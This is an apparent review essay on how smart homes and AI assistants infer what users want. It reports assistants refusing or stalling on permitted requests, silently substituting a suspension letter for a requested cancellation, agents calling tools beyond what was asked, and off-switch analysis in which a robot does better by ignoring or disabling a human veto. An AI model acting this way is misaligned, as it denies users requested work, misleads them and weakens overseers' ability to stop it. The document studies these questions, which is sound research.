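The philosophers Johnny Søraker and Philip Brey think there is a more basic problem than the choice of formula. In an article for Phillips and Wiegerling's *Ethical Challenges of Ubiquitous Computing* (2007), they argued that ambient intelligence presupposes behaviourism, here meaning the view that observers can reliably tell what people want from what they do. Most psychologists and philosophers of mind have given up that view.

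Their example is a person who picks up a cup of coffee. She may want the coffee, or she may want the cup, be moving it before a child spills it, or believe that it contains tea. Someone else who badly wants coffee may leave the cup alone because it looks too hot. Whether a desire leads to a particular act depends on the person's beliefs, fears and other desires, none of which a sensor registers.

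More observations of the same kind don't necessarily help a system choose between explanations. Suppose Nora turns her heating down on three evenings. Her house's software initially gives an 80 per cent chance that she has come to like cooler rooms and a 20 per cent chance that she is doing it for a guest. If both explanations predict those three evenings equally well, the odds stay at four to one. Only evidence that fits one explanation better than the other, such as movement in the spare bedroom, can shift them.

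People infer each other's wishes from behaviour and mostly get by, and software can likewise treat an act as one clue among several to what a person wants. The ambiguity is often harmless, since a person who presses a light switch in a dark room wants light, whatever she wants it for. Søraker and Brey have a stronger case against systems that respond to behaviour nobody meant as a signal. They contrast a lamp that responds to a clap with Mark Weiser's imagined bedroom, which takes its owner's restless rolling in the morning as a sign that she will soon want coffee, though she might be trying to get back to sleep. Gestures and facial expressions also differ between cultures, so a device that reads them well in one country may misread them in another.

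Behaviour can also mislead when people act against their own considered wishes. Søraker and Brey point out that someone who wants to escape pain doesn't always avoid it, for example when they go to the dentist. Nora's late reading, which she regrets the next day, is a harder case for a designer. She has had her lamp on at one o'clock on hundreds of nights, which is evidence that she wants it on then. Software that learned from this would get better at serving a wish that she wants help resisting. Both wishes are hers, and data about the lamp can't show which one she would rather the house served.

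People also change their behaviour to suit the system. Søraker and Brey compare this to training a pet, which requires gestures that are clearer and more predictable than people's natural ones. They assumed that the software would be no more intelligent than most pets, which no longer holds for large language models. They also worry that people, especially children, might carry the trained behaviour over to the rest of their lives, though this is a conjecture from the psychology of conditioning. They object to having users configure the device by hand because its whole appeal was that nobody would have to. Users who can't or won't configure it will adopt whatever behaviour it requires, while more skilled users will make it do what they want.

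### Living with the Nest

The Nest, which went on sale in October 2011 for $249, was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It built a heating and cooling schedule from its owner's adjustments over about a week, then kept revising it. If a motion sensor in the wall unit detected nobody for about two hours, the Nest switched to a setting for an empty home.

Yang and Newman, in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had bought a learning thermostat. Ten of them also kept a diary for three weeks, noting when they came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it. Most liked the device, mainly for its design and phone control, but they were less impressed by its learning. The researchers list nine people, many of whom kept regular hours, who found that it remembered their settings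 well enough, and eight who found that it worked badly.

One man was happy with his Nest thermostat in February 2012, but by August he was thinking of removing it. When his pregnant daughter visited and disliked the heat, the family turned the temperature down for her. The Nest added the change to its schedule as though they would want it every day. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he told the interviewers. Another participant had the opposite complaint, that a temperature set for the evening did not last the night, and called the device arrogant.

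Yang and Newman attribute the misreading to the Nest basing its schedule only on changes to the controls, when owners had no convenient way to mark a change as temporary. This extends Søraker and Brey's argument to a case they worried about less. Turning a dial is deliberate and about as clear a signal as anyone can give, but it conveys only a temperature. A thermostat that plans the following week has to infer how long that temperature will be wanted, who wants it and why.

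Several participants began to behave as Søraker and Brey had predicted. A man who worked from home noticed the house getting uncomfortably warm and found that the Nest had switched to its setting for an empty house. He turned that feature off, but still walked past the thermostat every hour for the next six hours so that it would detect him. A week later he regretted turning the feature off, because the air conditioning had run all day with nobody there. Another man saw that his early experiments had produced a "crazy" schedule, so he erased it and limited himself to three adjustments a day. A third suspected that he had corrected the Nest so often when it switched to the empty-house setting that it had learned to stop checking. Months later he decided that the wall unit was in a bad place. Each man was guessing how the Nest learned and changing his behaviour to match, so it was no longer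 learning from what he would naturally have done.

Yang and Newman suggest that people flag exceptional adjustments so that the system doesn't learn from them. They admit that people may not know at the time whether a change is exceptional. They also doubt that more sensors would solve the problem, because some events are too rare to form a pattern. Their participants could probably handle these difficulties better than most people, since 18 of the 19 people in charge of the thermostats were men, and the group was mostly affluent and good with technology.

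Yang and colleagues went back in 2013 and interviewed 15 people in nine households, 12 to 21 months after they had installed Nest thermostats. Many could not remember when they had last looked at the schedule. When the researchers asked them to check it and their energy records, people in four households were surprised by what they found. One man's thermostat had been cooling an empty house at weekends because he had never checked the "away" setting he used then. It was set to 80°F, whereas he had chosen 85°F for weekdays when he was out. A woman believed that her two Nests sensed when the family was home and knew what temperature they liked, but one of them had no schedule. Another man said he trusted the device because it was computerized and fancy and lit up when he put his hand near it.

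None of these people had corrected anything, so a system that treats a lack of complaints as success would have counted them as well served. All of them had bought the Nest partly to save energy, but it learned from their adjustments, which people make when they feel hot or cold. Yang and colleagues conclude that the immediate wish for comfort often overrode the general wish to save energy. This fits Søraker and Brey's point about considered wishes, though the owners may also have cared less about energy than they told the interviewers.

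The researchers propose a thermostat that saves energy automatically and lets people choose their comfort within limits. This respects the owners' stated goal of saving energy, but a designer decides how much weight that goal gets. Someone who is cold and cannot turn the heat up any further may not recognise the limit as her own wish.

### Poor guessers and excellent ones

Brey had described the general problem as a dilemma a year before his article with Søraker. He wrote that smart objects risk being either "half-witted" or "super smart". Half-witted objects will often act against their users' wishes. He thought this likely because people have trouble working out what they want, can't state their preferences for every future situation, and change their minds. Super-smart objects will guess correctly, but through reasoning too complex for anyone to follow. If such an object infers that its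 owner wants two hundred bottles of Chardonnay and she disagrees, she must again choose between its judgement and her own.

The 2012 Nest is a fairly good example of the half-witted kind. The argument about excellent guessers is weaker, because people can check a guess without understanding how the system made it. Nora could write down the temperature she would like each evening before seeing what the house has chosen, then compare the two after a month. She judges a friend's restaurant tips in much the same way. She can't use this method to check a conclusion if she has no view of her own about it, such as that she would be happier living somewhere else. The method also works less well if a year with the house has shaped what she writes down.

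Current language models don't fit either description neatly. They can read a long conversation, state what they think the person wants and give reasons, which Brey expected very capable systems to become unable to do. A user can dispute those reasons, even if they don't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Yet the same technology can still be half-witted, as Google's customers found when they tried to turn off their bedroom lights. Brey's dilemma covers how well a system guesses what its user wants, but not how much weight that guess gets when the user has just asked for something else.

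### When past conversations outweigh a request

*When History Overrides Intent* (Wei Yang, October 2026) examines assistants that put their picture of a user ahead of the user's current instruction. Yang first collected public reports of the problem. In one, a user asked for another image prompt and said it was the last attempt. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called the requests procrastination and declined to help. Such reports show that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

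To test it under controlled conditions, Yang had six models hold ten-round conversations with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a message that contradicted the earlier conversation. For example, after agreeing at length that the removal was right, he would ask for an email offering Alex the job back. In another test, a model helped a founder think through taking a company public. The founder decided during the conversation to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board about the decision.

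| Model | Messages about Alex supplied, of 45 | Supplied messages with changes nobody requested | Board emails that stated the founder's decision, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 9 | 0 |

The models understood the requests. When Wei Yang sent the messages about Alex to five of the models without any earlier conversation, they fulfilled all 130. When he invited the models to give an opinion after the request, 268 of 270 responses took a position based on the conversation, including those from models that had already supplied the message. The models differed in whether that position interfered with the task. All six now have more capable successors, which may behave differently.

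Some of this resistance is defensible. Claude refused outright in only three of its 41 failures, and otherwise asked the executive to explain or reconsider before it would write anything. The executive had reversed a serious decision without giving a reason, and a good human assistant might well have asked why. But Claude could have asked while handing over the draft. The board emails are harder to defend, because in 36 of the 90 runs the model wrote an email but replaced the founder's decision to stay private with a pause, a delay or a plan to go public later.

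An experiment with 360 American adults suggests that people often accept a letter that differs from the one they asked for. Participants worked with a scripted assistant on a letter supporting an investment, then decided to withdraw and asked for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment and didn't point out the difference. They could read the full text on the screen and request changes, but 45 of the 60 sent it. Only seven sent a cancellation, compared with 53 of 60 in the group whose assistant wrote the letter they requested. Participants rated the assistant that had swapped the letter as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that had followed the request. When the assistant objected openly, only 47 to 60 per cent sent a letter, but every letter they sent was a cancellation.

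The figure of 45 overstates how many people the assistant misled. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted suspension, and some may have read the letter and agreed with it. Even with the obedient assistant, 26 of 60 people ended up preferring suspension, so the wish to cancel a fictional investment was not very firm. The clearest cases are the 11 who sent the suspension letter and still said they wanted to cancel. The study covered only single conversations, and assistants with months of stored memories might behave differently. Even so, it shows a weakness in learning from corrections that Mozer's lighting test shares, because an assistant that treated an unedited letter as approval would have recorded all 45 users as satisfied, including those 11.

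### Instructions as evidence

OpenAI addressed this conflict the same month in a revision of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that models need to look beyond specific instructions to people's intentions and values. The Spec still treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations and memories to understand what someone intends and prefers. A model that gives instructions this much weight should write the email the founder asked for, and it can add its doubts next to it.

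The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version much like the old one in philosophy and practice, and objected that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance for difficult cases.

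It is difficult for an assistant to work out what someone wants when two of their instructions conflict. In one of the reports that Wei Yang collected, a programmer had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code, because he wanted to learn. He later asked for complete code and was delighted when the assistant refused. Like Ulysses, he had said beforehand which of his wishes should count. The founder had given no such instruction, so the model that rewrote her email could rely only on its own reading of her.

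Putting instructions first also does little to help a proactive system when it has no current instruction. The man whose daughter came to stay gave his Nest thermostat a clear instruction for that evening but none for the week after she left, when it still had to choose a temperature.

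## When a system acts, asks or does nothing

After the daughter went home, the Nest kept the cooler temperature. It could instead have gone back to the old schedule or asked her father which he wanted. Any system that has guessed what somebody wants must either act on the guess, ask about it or do nothing. The right choice depends on how likely the guess is to be correct and how much harm a mistake would do. It also depends on whether people lose something when a machine acts for them unasked, even if it guesses correctly.

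### Levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale of automation in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan and two other researchers published a revised version in 2000, and *Explorations of Autonomy* (Ball and Callaghan, 2012) applies that version to smart homes. The last column below shows what each level might mean if Nora's house did her grocery shopping.

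| Level | What the computer does | Nora's groceries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | She writes the list and places the order |
| 2 | Presents all the options | It shows her everything the shops sell |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows her three possible baskets |
| 4 | Suggests one | It shows her one basket |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It orders once she taps "yes" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | It orders in an hour unless she taps "no" |
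| 7 | Acts, then always reports | It orders and sends her a receipt |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | It orders, and she can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it sees fit | It orders, and the software decides whether to mention it |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | It orders whatever she says |

The largest step is from level 5 to level 6. Nora might get nearly the same message at both, but if she is asleep when it arrives, no food comes at level 5 and a full delivery comes at level 6. From level 7 up, she can only correct what the house has already done, and only if she hears about it.

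A single level of automation rarely describes a whole house. The 2000 version also divided automated work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Nora's refrigerator could record missing eggs without telling her but still need her approval to buy more. Ball and Callaghan add a fifth stage for smart homes, in which the system learns new rules and revises old ones.

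The scale suits single decisions better than long tasks. An AI agent, meaning software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps, may make hundreds of choices along the way. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, therefore define five levels by the role that remains for the user:

- An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps when called.
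- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over any part of it.
- A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent plans and works. The consultant can pause the agent but may have no way to take over.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- An observer can read a log of what the agent does and press an emergency off-switch.

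In the paper's running example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI. An agent that treats her as a consultant might ask what she needs from the final report. An agent that treats her as an approver picks a format and asks her to confirm it. Both agents ask her a question, but only the first lets her shape the decision rather than just accept or reject it.

Feng and colleagues argue that designers choose an agent's level, and that the agent's abilities don't determine that choice. A very capable agent can still check with its user before every step. If they are right, better software alone doesn't justify giving people less say, and a company that removes that check should be able to defend its decision. The researchers propose that independent bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may run in a given setting. But neither scale gives designers a way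 to choose a level.

### A rule for choosing

Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* proposed a way for a system to choose, case by case, whether to act, ask or do nothing. Horvitz worked at Microsoft Research on LookOut, an assistant for the company's email and calendar program. He trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something, then did nothing, asked the user or filled in an appointment.

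His rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose Nora's house can place a grocery order, and p is the probability that she wants it. An order she wants is worth 2 to her, because it saves her some trouble. An order she doesn't want is worth -6, because she has to cancel it, send it back or throw food away. A question is worth -0.5 whatever she answers, and doing nothing is worth 0.

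| Option | If she wants the order | If she doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | −0.5 | 2p − 0.5 |
| Order | 2 | −6 | 2p − 6(1 − p) = 8p − 6 |

The house should do nothing when p is below 0.25, because asking is better than doing nothing only when 2p is more than 0.5. It should order without asking when p is above about 0.92, because 8p − 6 is then more than 2p − 0.5. Between those values, it should ask. If it had no way to ask, it should order once p reaches 0.75.

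A question protects Nora from an unwanted order, which has an expected loss of 6(1 − p), but the question itself is a loss of 0.5. Above the upper threshold, the expected loss from an unwanted order is below 0.5, so the question isn't worth asking. A question also isn't worth asking when the mistake itself would be a loss of less than 0.5. This is probably true of most decisions about lamps, since she can correct a wrong one faster than she can read a message about it.

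The burden of a question matters just as much. If Nora gets so many questions that the burden of each one reaches 1.5, both thresholds move to 75 per cent and the house never asks. It then orders on guesses of 80 or 90 per cent, which it would previously have checked with her. A designer who thinks users hate questions will build a more automated house than one who doesn't, even if their software predicts equally well.

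Horvitz expected these values to change with the situation. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the system should be surer before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, the system can act on a weaker guess, because missing a wanted action does more harm then. LookOut also waited longer to make an offer when a message was longer, because people wanted time to read first. When it had too little information to complete a task, it did only part of it. For example, if it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. Nora's house could similarly fill a basket and leave the payment to her, so that a wrong guess would do much less harm.

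The rule works well only if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose the house assigns a probability of 95 per cent to orders that Nora wants only 80 per cent of the time. It places them without asking, and they are worth 0.4 to her on average, whereas asking would have been worth 1.1. The rule also depends on who chooses the other numbers. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Most people would probably struggle to say whether unwanted groceries are three times as bad as wanted ones are good. They might find it easier to say how high the probability should be before the house spends their money without asking.

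### What acting unasked costs

Horvitz assumed that people are typically better off if a system does what they want without asking them first. The table above reflects the same assumption, since a wanted order is worth 2 if the house doesn't ask and 1.5 if it does. But perhaps Nora suffers some loss, c, when the house orders without asking her, even if it orders what she would have chosen.

Ordering is then worth 8p − 6 − c, and it beats asking only when p is above (5.5 + c) ÷ 6. If c is 0.2, the threshold rises from 92 to 95 per cent. If c is 0.5 or more, even complete certainty doesn't justify ordering without asking. Horvitz's method allows for this, because anybody can enter a lower value for a wanted action that comes unasked, but it doesn't determine how large c should be.

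Much of the ethical dispute over proactive systems is about the size of c. Better predictions reduce the risk of unwanted orders but don't change c. Someone who thinks c is zero will have no objection to a sufficiently accurate house, while someone who thinks c is larger than the burden of a question will object however accurate the house is. Brey's worry about a house that always guesses correctly makes sense only if c is above zero. Mill might have counted Nora's lost practice at deciding as part of c. Sunstein would point out that some people prefer not to choose, and for them c may be zero and every question a nuisance. On Dworkin's account, c should also be small wherever Nora has endorsed the arrangement, for example by setting up a standing rule.

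The size of c varies with the decision. Hardly anyone would mind a house that correctly reorders dishwasher tablets. Suppose, however, that Nora quarrels with her sister, and her software correctly predicts that she will apologise and sends the exact words she would have written. Her sister still hasn't received an apology from Nora, so c is larger than the message's entire value.

An order brings Nora the same benefit whether or not she has approved it, so in this model a larger benefit doesn't directly favour skipping the question. This matters because a defender of her right to decide might object to giving it a numerical value if a big enough benefit could then override it. The drawbacks of asking can still outweigh c. If a pipe bursts while Nora is on a plane, waiting for her answer would flood the kitchen, so the house should turn off the water. Most people who believe in the right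 to decide would presumably accept that exception.

### Why a machine would let itself be stopped

So far the house decides whether to consult Nora, but does it have any reason to leave her a way of stopping it? *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this question with a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot is supposed to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once and bypass the human's off-switch, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

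"The Off-Switch Game" proves that a robot never does worse by waiting for a human to allow or stop its action, if the human always makes the right choice. She will stop the action only if it would be bad for her, and the robot has no reason to do anything that is bad for her. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, it does strictly better by waiting.

In the grocery example, if p = 0.95 and waiting carries no penalty, as in the original game, an immediate order is worth 8 × 0.95 − 6 = 1.6. If the house waits and Nora never makes a mistake, she lets through the 95 per cent of orders she wants and stops the rest, which is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. Her veto therefore adds 0.3, though it would add nothing if p were 1.

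Now suppose that Nora makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether or not she wants the order. She may misread the list or tap the wrong button. Waiting is then worth

0.95 × (1 − e) × 2 − 0.05 × e × 6 = 1.9 − 2.2e

This is more than 1.6 only if e is below about 14 per cent. If the house is 99 per cent sure, Nora has to be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. So as the house gets better at predicting her, she has to become more reliable to keep her veto. Most of the loss comes from stopping orders she would have wanted, which accounts for 1.9 of the 2.2 in the formula. Letting bad orders through accounts for the other 0.3.

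Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They write that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off-switch, but that this wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the difficulty is the toddler's limited reasoning. Few people would disagree about the toddler, but the same calculation applies to Nora with a different error rate. If she is wrong 20 per cent of the time when she is tired, and the house's system has a 95 per cent chance of being right, then by this reasoning it does better to ignore her in the evening.

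In the game, her veto therefore matters only as information about what is good for her, and the robot stops deferring to it when that information is too poor. Her ownership of the kitchen and the money makes no difference. Adding c, the loss to her from the house acting without waiting, protects the veto somewhat. If c is 0.5, the house should wait as long as she is wrong less than 36 per cent of the time, and even a house that is certain should wait if she is wrong less than 25 per cent of the time. But a veto that she keeps however often she is wrong can't come from this calculation, so somebody has to impose it on the machine as a limit.

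Two later papers extend the result. *The Off-Switch Game* assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic. It works out what the robot does for any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when people are imperfect, a robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper concludes that engineers should not build AI systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

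Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than its evidence warrants becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from, so designers can't simply make the machine as unsure as possible. They also acknowledge an important limit of their game: the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. With other sources, a robot might do better to disable the off-switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide. A house full of sensors has many other sources, so this argument for an off-switch is weaker there.

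A company can apply the same reasoning for its refrigerators, even if the machines themselves never override their owners. If its records show that customers often cancel orders and then place them again, the company may conclude that the cancel button does more harm than good and move it to a submenu.

### Letting users set the level

If people differ over what a question costs and how much they mind a machine acting unasked, they could set the level themselves. Ball and Callaghan built such a system in the iSpace, a two-bedroom test flat at the University of Essex with networked sensors, lights, heating, curtains and doors. It ran on rules such as "if the room is occupied, turn on the lights", and the resident chose how the flat acquired them:

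- At full autonomy, as they call it, the software learned rules from the resident's behaviour and put them into effect.
- At high autonomy, it learned rules but needed the resident to confirm them.
- At low autonomy, the resident wrote the rules and could ask for suggestions.
- At no autonomy, the resident wrote the rules without help.

Each rule has a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the researchers' example, a rule takes effect at 0.9. The software gives a newly learned rule 0.1 and adds 0.1 each time the resident repeats the action, so at the highest setting the flat would start to copy a habit after about nine occasions. At the next setting down, the score can't pass 0.75 until the resident confirms the rule. Learned rules lose confidence over time and eventually disappear. Rules that a resident writes keep a score of 1 permanently, under the principle "User is King".

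That principle protects residents from software that slowly discards their instructions. It also protects instructions they have forgotten, such as the ones Dimitrios gave his device and never updated. The settings govern how rules are made, so at the second-highest setting the flat asks once and acts on the rule from then on.

In a survey and in trials in the flat, Ball and Callaghan found that people wanted different levels of automation for different devices. Many would leave lighting and air conditioning to the software, because these follow a routine and mistakes don't matter much. Many would not let it control the curtains, which might open at an embarrassing moment. Horvitz's rule would lead to much the same choices, since an unwanted action does more harm with the curtains. Many participants preferred to control music and films themselves, because these depend on mood, which is hard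 for software to predict. Some said they might hand over more control if the software proved reliable.

In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), researchers at Mercedes-Benz and two universities, asked 126 people how much a car should do by itself for each of 14 functions. The scale ran from 0 (no support) through 1 (suggestions), 2 (acting with approval) and 3 (acting unless the user vetoes it) to 4 (acting alone). Most averages lay between 1 and 2. Weather updates scored highest, at 2.77, followed by ambient lighting at 2.48. Overtaking scored 1.48, sending a text message 1.15 and starting a film 0.53. People wanted less automation where they saw a risk to safety or privacy, or of embarrassment.

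Participants could tick more than one level for each function. They ticked approval 534 times and veto 258 times. Both let the user say no, but if the user doesn't respond, a system that needs approval does nothing, while one that only allows a veto goes ahead. A driver has good reasons for not responding, so the preference for approval seems sensible.

The researchers also tried to predict the right level of automation for a function from ratings of its features, such as safety risk and urgency. Their models could roughly rank new functions, but predicted individual people's preferences hardly better than a trivial guess. Differences between functions explained 20 per cent of the variation in preferences, and another 20 per cent came from some people wanting more automation in general. The remaining 60 per cent came from individual preferences about particular functions, or was noise. Zepf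 and colleagues can't separate the two, and the noise may be considerable, because participants judged each function without being told the situation. A carmaker could use the results to decide that lighting should be more automated than phone calls, but would need to let drivers change the setting.

A single dial may also combine things that people would rather set separately. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) describes SpotMe, a browser assistant that helps people explore a website of public data. It monitors the screen, what the user says while thinking aloud, and mouse and keyboard activity. Every 15 seconds, a language model chooses between staying silent, asking a question and helping directly. Like Horvitz's rule, it weighs the downsides of intervening against those of staying silent. Users can switch off each kind of sensing and separately limit what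 SpotMe may do, for example by allowing it only to ask questions or by keeping it silent.

The researchers first ran a trial with 14 people in which a researcher secretly played the assistant. The researcher could see the screen and hear the user, but still often misjudged when to offer help. Participants accepted 38 of the 70 unrequested offers, or 54 per cent. At that acceptance rate, and with the costs in the grocery example, an assistant should ask before helping.

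Sixteen other people then used the software for about 90 minutes and chose the settings they would want on their own computers. Seven allowed direct help, four allowed only questions and two wanted silence. The other three said it would depend on the situation. Nine of the 16 left all the sensing on, but four of those nine restricted SpotMe to questions or silence. One of them wanted it to keep tracking her work so that it would already have the background when she asked for help.

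This suggests that designers shouldn't treat permission to watch as permission to act, or assume that people who want fewer interruptions also want less sensing. But the study made it easy to leave the sensing on. Participants used a researcher's computer and a public website, so SpotMe could observe little of their private lives, and everyone started with all the sensing on and direct help allowed. They might have chosen differently at home. One participant wanted the software to ignore private conversations if her husband came into the room.

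She had chosen silence, but she still wanted SpotMe to speak up if she was completely misreading the data. A ceiling doesn't allow that exception, because it blocks important warnings as well as trivial tips. Thresholds like Horvitz's do allow it, because they take account of the consequences of staying silent, but unlike a ceiling, they leave the software to judge what is important.

SpotMe also has a panel that lists the times it evaluated whether to help and decided not to, with the reasons. Until they read the panel, three participants had thought SpotMe was silent because it was delayed or waiting for a question. Khan and colleagues report that one participant moved from direct help to questions partly because she could look up later what she had missed. Nora could use a similar list to see which orders her house had nearly placed, and check whether her thresholds were too high before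 it bought anything. As with the Nest, once participants knew what SpotMe monitored, some changed how they clicked or spoke so that it would interpret them correctly.

### Agents that exceed the request

Settings help only if the software keeps to them. SpotMe passes the user's limits to its language model, but a separate program checks the model's decision and blocks anything above the ceiling. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that such a check is needed. It tested how far agents go beyond a request when no outside limit stops them.

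Researchers gave seven language models from four Chinese families requests in eight areas, including banking, healthcare and smart homes. In each area the models could call six tools, which are functions that do things such as look up a bank balance. The researchers had determined the smallest set of tools that would satisfy each request, and all seven models used more than that. DeepSeek-v3 came closest, using 1.18 times as many tools as necessary, while its successor DeepSeek-v4-Pro used 2.39 times as many. DeepSeek-v3's result is less impressive because it also missed more of the tools it needed than any other model did.

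Agents did worst in smart homes, where they called an average of 2.37 times as many tools as necessary. When a user asked what was happening at home, one agent called five tools, though the researchers counted only the camera feed as necessary. Other tools available in that area included the door-lock records, the energy data and the household's saved routines. These tools only read information, so the smart-home figure shows that agents look at more than they need, but does not measure unrequested changes to the house.

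The wording of the request mattered most. Agents stayed almost entirely within precise requests, but used about 2.7 times as many tools as necessary for vague ones. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a threshold much like Horvitz's. An agent should use a tool if the probability that it is needed exceeds the harm of an unnecessary call, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of missing a necessary call. With the grocery figures this gives 6 ÷ (6 + 2), or 75 per cent, the same as for a house that can't ask. If an agent behaves as though missing a necessary call were three times as bad as making an unnecessary one, the threshold drops to 25 per cent. A vague request makes many tools look at least that likely to be needed. They offer this as an interpretation and did not look for such a threshold inside the models.

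Their standard is also strict, because it counts a call as necessary only if the user's words literally require it. A resident who asks what is happening at home might well want to know who came through the front door. The researchers had people judge 340 of the extra calls as if they had made the requests themselves. They judged 71 per cent unwanted, 17 per cent neutral and 12 per cent wanted. The unwanted share was 93 per cent for precise requests and 64 per cent for vague ones. The strict standard therefore exaggerates the problem somewhat, but most of the extra calls were unwanted even after vague requests.

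Some instructions reduced unnecessary tool use. Without any, the agents used on average 1.72 times as many tools as necessary. Telling them to do only what the user had explicitly asked reduced this to 1.42, and telling them to access as little data as possible reduced it to 1.18, though they then missed more of the tools they needed. Having them first state what the user wanted made no difference. In a separate test with less precise requests, agents that had to justify each call used slightly more tools than before. They used fewer only when they also had to remove the calls they couldn't justify.

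A list of permitted tools worked best, but only if it was exact. The more unnecessary tools the researchers added to the list, the more of them the agents used. A household that wants to control an agent this way has to know in advance which tools each request needs, and much of the reason for having an agent is to avoid that kind of work.

The remaining method let the agent ask a question when a request was unclear. This brought the average down to 1.09, but the agents then used only 74 per cent of the tools they needed, compared with 95 per cent when they had an exact list, mainly because the test had nobody to answer their questions. At home, Nora could have told the agent in a few seconds that she only wanted to know whether the parcel had come.

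## Feeling in control and being in control

Being asked about the parcel would have let Nora limit what the agent looked at, and it would probably also have made her feel more in charge. People can feel more in control without gaining any control. Felt control is how much control people believe or report they have, and it may be higher or lower than their actual control. Psychologists also study the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action and its effects. Researchers often use these feelings to judge how automation affects people, because they are much easier to measure than autonomy.

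### Ratings and misjudged intervals

The simplest way to measure whether people feel in control is to ask them. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had people steer a robot arm and rate their agreement with statements such as "I felt as if I was causing the movement I saw." Answers like these depend on how people understand the statement and on what they think the researcher hopes to hear.

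Researchers can also measure the feeling of control indirectly, without asking people about it. In 2002 the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and his colleagues reported that when people deliberately press a button that causes a beep, they tend to place the press slightly too late and the beep slightly too early, so the interval seems shorter than it was. If something else moves their finger, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, the interval tends to seem longer. Haggard called the shortening intentional binding, and researchers treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

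*I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) brought the method to research on computer interfaces and describes two versions of it. In the first, people watch a small clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds and report where the hand was when they pressed a button or heard a beep. Researchers compare these reports with trials in which the press causes no beep or the beep comes without a press. If someone places the press 15 milliseconds later when it causes a beep, and the beep 45 milliseconds earlier when they caused it, the total binding is 60 milliseconds. In the second version, people estimate the interval between press and beep. This version is less robust but quicker, and it works for tasks that keep the eyes busy.

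Binding can change even when people's control over an outcome stays the same. Coyle and colleagues found substantially stronger binding when people tapped their own arm, which a sensor detected, than when they pressed a key, although tapping gave them no more control over the beep that followed. Bergström et al. (2022) consider it unclear whether the objective and subjective measures concern control in the same sense.

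### Automated flight

The first experiment to apply intentional binding to automation used a flight simulator. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested 13 people at a French aerospace laboratory, none of whom had particular expertise in flying. When another aircraft appeared on their path, a new heading had to be chosen, set and engaged with a button. In one condition the participant did all three steps. In the other three, the computer chose the heading, chose and set it, or did everything. A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds later, reporting whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated this delay, and after each block of nine trials they rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

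With each step up in automation, the estimated delay grew and the ratings fell. Each person's estimates and ratings were closely related, with an average correlation of −0.84, though each correlation rests on only four pairs of values. At the shortest delay, automation did not significantly affect the estimates. The fully automatic condition is also hard to compare with the rest, because there was no button press and participants had to time the delay from a green light.

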